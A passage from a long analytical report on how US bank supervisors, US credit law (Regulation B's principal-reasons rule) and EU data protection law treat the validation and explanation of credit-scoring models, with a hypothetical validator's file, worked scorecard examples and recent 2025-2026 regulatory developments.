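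The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act makes agencies send new rules to Congress, which can strike them down, and it defines "rule" broadly enough to cover documents that bind nobody. The finding therefore doesn't show that the guidance carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label, as the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* claims. The examiners better explain the guidance's force.

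### What the 2026 guidance asks for

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced SR 26-2, the agencies attribute the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the revision a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach. The guidance itself is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

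How much checking a model needs depends mainly on its materiality, which combines exposure (for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects) with purpose. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. A complex model carries more inherent risk, but complexity alone does not make it material.

The 2026 revision keeps conceptual soundness as part of validation. Validators assess and document the model's design, its construction and the tests that developers ran, looking at the quality and extent of that evidence. Their review of the design covers the main choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and selection of data.

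Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Back-testing, for instance, runs a model on past cases whose results the bank already knows. If errors stay beyond the bank's thresholds, it may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. A model could do very well in this analysis even if nobody can explain how it works.

Ongoing monitoring continues the check as products, customers and markets change. The bank decides how often to report based on the model and how quickly new data arrive. Under a good plan, the bank also revisits the limitations developers recorded at the start.

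Effective challenge means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to "effect any change". The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about the reviewers' position on the organisation chart. So the people who must understand the model are specialists inside the bank or hired by it. The guidance gives the borrower no role, and US credit law separately covers the reasons a lender owes to people it refuses.

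Vendor models make understanding harder to define. A vendor may keep its code, data and method secret, and the agencies accept this. They still regard it as sound practice for the bank to develop an understanding of the model, "including its conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance". A bank cannot trace a computation in code it has never seen, so it must be able to get the understanding the agencies have in mind from the vendor's description and from running the model.

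Under SR 26-2, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it. In such cases the agencies suggest paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected by them, and adding controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This is the closest the guidance comes to a deployment condition, but the bank imposes it on itself and needs no supervisor's consent.

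### "Interpretability measures"

One sentence in the passage on conceptual soundness is directly relevant to neural networks. The agencies accept that a validator will sometimes need to evaluate the theory behind a model, but where that is less practical, they allow alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

Under this sentence, a model can be fit for a bank to use even if nobody can usefully evaluate the theory behind it. The theory behind a regression is an economist's claim about why people default. The developers of a neural network may have no such claim, because training found the pattern. The validator can use a substitute for evaluating the theory and still report on conceptual soundness, but she must also examine the data, the assumptions and the developers' tests.

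The sentence also joins its options with "or", so a bank could choose benchmarking, compare its network with an older model, and look no further inside the network. In SR 11-7, benchmarking was part of ongoing monitoring and checked a model's outputs against an alternative. Under the 2026 text, it can replace an evaluation of theory, although two models can agree because they share a mistake. If the bank trained both on the same flawed records, their agreement is little evidence that either is right. The agencies warn, in a passage about aggregate risk, that common data or methods can affect several models at once.

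The agencies do not define "interpretability measures". The phrase would cover a chart of how the output changes with one input, a ranking of inputs by influence, or a circuit. These show very different things. A ranking, for example, shows which inputs mattered to the output but not how the network combined them. The agencies also set no standard of faithfulness, so a validator has no ground in the text for rejecting a ranking that misdescribes the network. The text does not settle which models count as the "other models", or who decides.

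Some vagueness is reasonable because the guidance has to cover both fraud detectors and mortgage models, and a rule that named one technique would soon be out of date. In practice, the bank picks the measure, and its own reviewers decide whether it is good enough.

### The limits of SR 26-2

The agencies state that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, a deliberate break with the habits that developed around SR 11-7. A footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore still object that a bank is lending recklessly based on a model it never checked, but no longer merely that it skipped a step in the guidance.

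The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is also relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The definition of a model is narrower than in 2011, covering complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories and excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software that don't apply such theories. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in the same bulletin.

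In another footnote, the agencies describe generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Banks are to rely on their own risk management and governance for them. So the fullest account that US bank supervisors give of understanding a model does not apply to a large language model, even if a bank uses it to assess loans. It still applies to a neural network that only outputs a probability of default.

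Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, soon asked whether the agencies' AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). She expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of these systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The American Banker piece agreed with removing a framework that did not fit language models, but called it risky not to replace it, because examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges those models. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations.

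In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

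### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic systems

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order issued that autumn. "Super intelligence" covers the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the framework applies to ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

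The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and refers to the April guidance for other systems. The framework's overarching principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying risk by those consequences, the agency the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft memos.

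The sixteen components of the framework include testing, documentation, data governance and vendor risk. None of the sixteen has explainability as its heading. It comes in as a factor in classifying risk. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists six factors that examiners may consider:

- the consequence and reversibility of a decision or action
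- the potential effect on customers, finances, compliance or operations
- the system's autonomy and permissions
- the sensitivity of the data
- the ability to explain or trace outputs
- where the system came from, including reliance on outside suppliers

The OCC's standard for explaining an output is fairly modest. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the factor depends on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties, such as the notices that lenders send to refused applicants. A bank could meet that standard with a record of the facts and rules behind a decision, without identifying a circuit in the model. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) similarly mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, which logs could provide.

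The factors are used to sort systems into four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that may affect customers or finances, and Tier 4 covers systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted loan underwriting as an example of Tier 2. The tiers have no fixed controls, though a riskier system may warrant less autonomy, more testing and closer human oversight. A system whose outputs nobody can trace would probably face more controls, but the framework does not automatically prohibit it.

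Under the framework, unlike the older approach to validation, a single validation before launch may not be enough for systems that give varying outputs or change when someone updates the model or rewrites its instructions, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. Circuits have a similar problem. If a supplier updates a model in June, a circuit that researchers traced in May describes a version the bank no longer uses.

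However, the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown points out that its language is largely permissive, describing what banks "may" document and "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which also does not bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

### A validator's file for a default model

In a hypothetical case, a bank with $80 billion in assets wants to replace a logistic regression with a neural network that estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The developers trained the network on 200,000 past loans, with 40 facts about each borrower. It generates no text and takes no actions, so SR 26-2 applies. A validator would have to adapt the circuit methods described earlier, which were designed for language models, because this network doesn't process words and has no attention heads.

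*Purpose and materiality.* The file opens by stating that the model is for approving or refusing loans of up to $25,000. The bank lends $3 billion a year this way, so it rates the model as highly material. Identifying a circuit inside the model would add nothing to this part of the file.

*Design and data.* The developers record why they preferred a network to a regression, how they defined default, and which facts they left out. The validator finds two problems with the data and records both as limitations. The data include only people the bank accepted, so the network has never learned what happens to the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse. Also, 30,000 of the loans come from a period when the bank let struggling borrowers pause their payments but recorded them as paying on time. She could not have found the first problem by studying the network's circuits, because the missing applicants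 left no trace in the network.

*Interpretability measures and benchmarking.* She raises the credit card balance of a typical applicant step by step and holds everything else fixed. The estimated chance of default rises from 3% to 7% as the balance approaches 80% of the card's limit, then falls to 4% at the limit. Nobody at the bank can explain why a borrower who has run out of credit should be safer. Comparing the network with the old regression doesn't reveal the problem, because the network ranks borrowers better overall.

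A circuit would help most here. She guesses that people with full cards were the most likely to pause their payments, so the network learned to treat a full card as a good sign. To test this, she could find the units that respond to a full card, replace their output with its average, and see whether the dip disappears. She could also check whether the same units respond to other facts, in which case the fault would affect more than full cards.

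However, she can run a simpler test by asking the developers to retrain the network without the 30,000 paused loans. If the dip goes away, those loans caused it, and she learns this without knowing anything about the units. Retraining takes little compute for a small network and a great deal for a frontier model, so the case for circuit analysis gets stronger as the model grows.

*Outcomes analysis.* She runs the network on 35,000 loans that the bank made after the training period and groups them by estimated risk.

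| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 210 |
| 3% | 10,000 | 300 | 290 |
| 8% | 5,000 | 400 | 560 |

The estimates are good for the safer groups, but in the riskiest group 11.2% of borrowers defaulted, 40% more than expected and far more than chance would explain. The bank could multiply the estimates for that group by 1.4, an adjustment that bankers call an overlay. This would correct the average, but if the error comes from borrowers whose cards are full, the estimates for everyone else in the group would be too high. A circuit could help her choose between an overlay and rebuilding the model, but so could splitting the group by card balance, which takes an afternoon.

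The bank has to wait up to a year to learn whether a new borrower defaults. Until then, it can monitor whether applicants are changing, for example whether more of them have credit cards at their limit. If the validator has identified the units behind the dip, the bank could also record how often they tip an application towards approval. That would give an earlier warning than defaults, but it would be only as reliable as the circuit analysis.

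*Effective challenge.* The file records her objection, the developers' reply and what changed. If the lending department wants to launch anyway, it matters whether she has the standing to stop it. A circuit may strengthen her case, but if only the developers can read it, it could weaken the challenge by making her rely on the people she is meant to check.

*Use before validation.* Suppose the old model's supplier ends support in March, before the retrained network is ready. The bank could start with the flawed network, cap loans at $5,000 and have a loan officer decide every application with a card balance above 80% of the limit. The 80% boundary comes from the chart. If a circuit showed that the same units also respond to other facts, the boundary would have to be wider.

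If the bank had bought the network from a vendor that keeps its weights secret, she could still produce the chart, the benchmark and the table, but she could not disable a unit or retrain the network. The file could include a circuit only if the vendor reported one, and nobody at the bank could repeat the vendor's experiment.

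## Credit refusals: the principal reasons rule

The bank supervisors' guidance leaves out refused borrowers, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives them a right to an explanation. Congress passed the Act in 1974, and it bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts that in 1976 Congress added the duty to give refused applicants the "principal reasons". The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains, along with an official commentary on how to apply it.

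### What the lender must tell the applicant

A lender owes this explanation after any "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening a customer's terms or declining to raise a credit limit. It generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

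Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to be "specific". A letter stating only that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards, or scored too low, does not comply. The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, but the CFPB comments that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful".

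Because the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can usually guess whether the period was too short or too long, but not always. Under the old scorecard, where points rose and fell as length of residence increased, an applicant who read "length of residence" in her letter and waited another year at the same address before reapplying could get fewer points than before.

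A lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that produced the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If the lender refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason. These rules cover the whole decision, which may include steps that don't involve a model.

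According to Selbst and Barocas, most lenders pick their reasons from a sample form attached to Regulation B, because proper use of the form protects them from liability. The form lists 23 reasons, such as "no credit file" and "temporary or irregular employment", and has a blank for any other reason.

### Deriving the reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both can be illustrated with an invented scorecard that has four factors and a pass mark of 150.

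One way is for the lender to average the points on each factor for everyone whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, then find the factors where the applicant fell furthest below those averages.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near-passing applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Card balances | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 |
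| Income | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Total | 105 | 153 | 48 |

The applicant is 45 points below the pass mark. The principal reasons for her refusal, in order, are payment history, card balances and length of credit history. Income cannot be one of them, because she scored higher on it than the applicants who narrowly passed. A higher income might still have earned her more points, but the method compares her with those applicants, not with a perfect score.

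It is less clear whether the letter should include the third factor, because neither Regulation B nor the commentary defines how large a shortfall makes a reason "principal". There is a good argument for including it here. If she had matched the near-passing average on only payment history and card balances, she would have scored 148 and the lender would still have refused her.

The other way is to compare her with all applicants, including those the lender refused. Suppose their averages are 48 for payment history, 26 for card balances, 24 for length of credit history and 33 for income. She is now 18 points below average on payment history, 6 below on card balances and 9 below on length of credit history, and 7 points above average on income. Her length of credit history now counts against her more than her card balances, so a lender that names only two reasons would give different ones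 depending on the comparison it chose. The commentary allows both comparisons.

Selbst and Barocas describe a harder case, which the legal scholar Winnie Taylor devised soon after Congress passed the Act. An applicant misses the pass mark by one point on a scorecard with eight factors. One more point on any factor would have changed the result, so all eight could count as principal reasons. A letter listing all eight would be accurate but would hardly help the applicant decide what to do.

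### Inputs that interact

The scorecard method works because each factor has its own points, which mean the same thing for every applicant. A neural network assigns no such points, and the effect of one input may depend on the others. The bank's hypothetical default model uses 40 facts about each borrower, so it has 780 pairs of inputs that could interact.

A single pair is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a network estimates the following chances of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%.

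| | Low card balances | High card balances |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 4% | 7% |
| Missed payments | 7% | 16% |

Each problem adds three percentage points by itself, but the two together add twelve. The estimate for an applicant with both is 16%, so the lender refuses her. Some of the people who only just passed, at 7%, missed payments but kept their balances low. Compared with them, her only shortcoming is her card balances. The others had high balances but always paid on time, and compared with them, her only shortcoming is her missed payments. The lender cannot average the points these people received on each factor, because the model does not assign a fixed number of points to each factor. Missed payments raise the estimate by three percentage points for someone with low balances and by nine for someone with high balances.

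The lender could accurately name both factors, but the applicant would probably conclude that she has to fix both, when fixing either would get her the loan. In the scorecard example, matching the near-passing average on any two of the three factors would still have left her below the pass mark. The letters in the two cases would look much the same, and the lender would not have to tell her which case was hers, because it need not explain how a factor counted.

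The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons, but this is little help when neither comparison can be done in the usual way. Feature-attribution tools estimate how much each input contributed to an output. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapts one of these tools to refusals by models in which two or three factors interact.

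The legal test is vague here too. As Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), neither the statutes nor Regulation B defines a principal reason well, and the commentary's two methods date from 1985. The vagueness leaves lenders free to use newer methods, but it also makes it hard for a refused applicant to show that her lender chose the wrong reason.

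### Why a correct circuit is not a notice

Suppose researchers find the units in this network that respond when missed payments and high balances occur together. When they disable those units, the estimate for such borrowers falls from 16% to 10%, and every other check succeeds. The lender would know more about its model than Regulation B requires, but it still could not send the circuit to the applicant as her statement of reasons.

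A circuit describes a model's internal components, but the applicant is entitled to the factors in her own case. To produce the notice, someone would have to translate "these units were active" into "missed payments" and "card balances". This is feasible in ordinary lending because, as Selbst and Barocas note, experts usually choose the inputs to credit models by hand, so the inputs already have names. It would be harder if a lender fed a network raw bank records and the network built its own features from them.

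The applicant also needs to know about one decision, whereas *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* measures how well a circuit matches the full model over a whole dataset. A circuit could match well on average but leave out an unusual factor that led to this applicant's refusal, and the commentary forbids omitting a principal reason. Even an account of how the network processed her application would not show which factors were principal unless someone compared her with applicants who passed. It would also miss a refusal that a loan officer made after the network had approved her.

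The circuit may also be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their methods. A lender would therefore need to test any reasons it drew from a published circuit.

The circuit would belong in the lender's own files. If the refusal letters blame missed payments but the circuit shows that the network relies on something closely related instead, such as the type of lender the applicant used before, the lender learns that its letters are inaccurate. That would be a valuable check on whether the lender is meeting its duty, though a simpler test might be enough, as with the bank validator's file.

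### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB concluded that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give such reasons, and its "lack of understanding of its own methods is therefore not a cognizable defense".

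The principal reasons rule comes closer than anything else in US credit law to barring models that nobody understands. But it covers only credit decisions, and a lender can comply by giving true reasons, without describing the model's mechanism. A lender that fails to comply risks enforcement or a lawsuit only after the refusals have gone out.

In a footnote, the CFPB addressed lenders that generate explanations after the fact. Such explanations approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which the agency warned may be impossible for models that are harder to interpret. It did not say how close an approximation has to be.

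Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023), a lender may not tick the nearest item on the sample form if it is inaccurate. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, for example, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts her income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop. The CFPB cited a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines for spending at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

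Neither circular is in force as CFPB guidance. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it now issues guidance only where that is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong enough interest in relying on the documents to justify keeping them. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", since the CFPB planned to keep reviewing which documents to retain, but it does not intend to rely on them in the meantime. The CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular now has only a note that the content has been archived.

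In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB made no specific criticism of either circular on refusal letters. It did complain that many of the documents misread the statutes, and gave as an example an opinion on fees for account information. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents consumers' interests, therefore goes slightly too far when it comments in its library entry for the notice that the CFPB does not question the analysis or conclusions of any of the documents.

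The withdrawal has limited effect because the circulars were never binding. The CFPB itself had described them as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements. The binding duty is in the Act and Regulation B, and the passages of the commentary that the CFPB relied on were still in place in August 2026. A court could read those passages as the CFPB did in 2022. But without the circulars, a lender with an opaque model has less reason to fear that the agency will act on that reading.

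### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the notice rule. The agency removed the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

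The first change limits what a refusal letter can show. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that, under the new commentary, a neutral factor breaches the Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that ground. A letter can reveal the factor, and a circuit might reveal that a network uses it as a proxy, but neither would show what the developers intended. Evidence of that is more likely to be in the records of how they built the model.

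Under a separate rule of May 2026, lenders covered by the CFPB's data collection on small-business lending will not have to report their reasons for refusals to the agency, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. They must still give reasons to applicants.

NCLC reports a pending case in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the April amendments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed another on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The second case contests the same three changes, so its outcome does not affect the notice rule.

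### Whether the rule assumes a describable and intuitive model

Selbst and Barocas argue that rules like this one work as intended only if people can describe the model in a few words and find the description sensible. They call a refusal letter an "outcome-based" explanation, meaning that it explains the decision and not the model. European data protection law, by contrast, appears to require some account of the model's rules.

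Their argument about description concerns inscrutable models. Four properties make a model easier to follow:

- linearity, where an input always changes the output at the same rate
- monotonicity, where an input always pushes the output in the same direction
- continuity, where a small change in an input never causes a sudden jump
- low dimensionality, meaning few inputs

A person can work out such a model's output in her head. The more of these properties a model lacks, the less a person can learn about it from a list of four factors. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas thought that lenders were mostly not using models that complex, probably because of the notice rules.

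Selbst and Barocas's second argument would apply even if every model were simple. When people read that a lender refused someone for missed payments, they accept the reason because they already believe that missed payments predict default. The letter gives no evidence for that belief, so readers rely on intuition. Intuition is enough to judge obviously good or bad reasons, but it fails for relationships that are real but strange, and much of the purpose of machine learning is to find those. As an example, Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone by the fruit he eats for breakfast.

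They also doubt that the letters do much to expose discrimination. A lender that uses a factor closely tied to race can truthfully name that factor in the letter. The applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot tell whether the lender refuses people like her more often than others.

The commentary partly answers the point about intuition. Its "age of automobile" example shows that the drafters expected some factors to look odd and wanted lenders to disclose them anyway. The CFPB added in 2023 that an exact reason may matter even more when its link to repayment is not obvious. So a lender can comply without an intuitive model. An applicant who learns that her profession counted against her can complain or try another lender without knowing why the model used it. The deeper problem remains that she cannot tell whether the factor was sound.

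The CFPB's 2022 circular turns the supposed assumption that lenders can describe their reasons into a requirement, so a lender that cannot describe them may not use the model. Selbst and Barocas's observation about simple credit models suggests that the duty had this effect long before the circular. The requirement has limits, though, because when two inputs interact, a lender can name both correctly and still leave the applicant with the wrong idea of what to change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that the purposes of these notices, which include preventing discrimination, affect what counts as accurately identifying the principal reasons. On that approach, a correct list of factors could still fall short.

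Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the law should not require AI to be explainable when the prevailing methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision, guide anyone's planning or support moral and legal judgements. This is a good objection to a statute that would accept the output of any explanation tool. It is less persuasive against Regulation B, which requires the lender to give the actual reasons even if its tools cannot find them. If Congress dropped this duty because the tools are poor, lenders with opaque models would gain most, and refused applicants would lose their chance to spot a simple mistake, such as someone else's missed payment being recorded as theirs.

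## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

The European Union's closest equivalent to the US duty to state principal reasons comes from data protection law and is not limited to credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations may use information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human involvement.

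Article 22 works as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to find out, on request, whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked. None of these articles contains the word "explanation".

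### The dispute over whether the right existed

Recital 71 of the GDPR, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not bind anyone by themselves. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision, because legislators had left it out of the binding text and the "envisaged consequences" mentioned in Article 15 are consequences that have not happened yet. On this reading, Article 15 entitles people only to a general description of the system, which an organisation could write before deciding anything.

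Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that she needs enough of it to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that describing a system and explaining a decision are separate, since someone who knows a system's rules and her own data can work out the result.

Other scholars thought the right would matter little even if it existed. *Slave to the Algorithm?* had already argued that it was probably not the remedy people were looking for. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the equivalent rule in the GDPR's predecessor, the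 1995 directive, as a "dead letter" and suggests that Article 22 could plausibly become one too. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) emphasizes contesting decisions and argues that any evidence that helps people understand how a decision came about can count as an explanation, not only the output of current explanation tools.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

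Credit agencies usually score people on behalf of other companies. A customer who was refused credit could therefore have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

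National courts differ over how easily a customer can show this. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, unless someone proves otherwise. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), was stricter in the case of a man who wanted to know the logic behind a credit score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court thought it enough that the company could have refused him because of the score, but the higher court required evidence of a concrete decision that affected him.

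Article 22 usually does not apply if a person makes the final decision. Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) describes a tool that estimates job seekers' prospects. An Austrian court accepted the tool after confirming that advisers kept full authority over decisions.

### The refused phone contract

The CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrets protected anything it had not already told her.

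What it had told her was that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her for poor credit. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the company disclosed nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged them, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company owed her. His minimum list was:

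- the personal data that the company had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

He also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the answer. The SAFE Finance Blog classifies the formula as a "global" explanation, one that covers how the model treats everyone, whereas the values assigned to CK concern only her.

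### What the CJEU required

The CJEU began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs among the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require the information to be useful, while the Spanish and Polish versions stress its importance. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text has a word for procedure and the Polish text a word for principles. The court combined the two in its test, so a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

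The information exists mainly so that the person affected can give her view and contest the decision. She cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons, so she must receive the information in a form she can understand. The CJEU therefore recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result. This is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position than to that of Wachter and her colleagues.

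The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Simply handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The expert's formula would therefore not have met the company's duty, and the company need not disclose its full algorithm. But a company must explain which data it used even if the operations are complex. The CFPB took a similar position in its 2022 circular. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why its actual result differed from the one it gave CK.

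For profiling like this, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept information on how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. On the invented US scorecard, for example, a lender could tell the applicant with 105 points that she needed 150. She would have scored 158 if her payment history, card balances and length of credit history had matched those of the applicants who narrowly passed, but a US lender only has to name those factors.

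A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

### How authorities and courts have applied the judgment

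Less than two weeks later, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular to the trade association for credit agencies, concluding that companies now faced a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that the explanation had to concern the individual's own case, and that a company that failed to provide one could be fined.

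In September the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied the standard to the credit agency KSV1870. A man had used a service to find an electricity and gas contract. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. KSV1870 had sent the energy supplier a score, and the supplier appears to have refused everyone who scored 400 or higher, with higher scores meaning more risk.

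KSV1870 had listed the variables behind the score and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority pointed out that no other effect is possible, so this explained nothing. It gave the agency four weeks to provide an account that an average person could understand, covering:

- which of his data it had used, and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the calculation
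- how much each input mattered and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect whether he got or kept a contract

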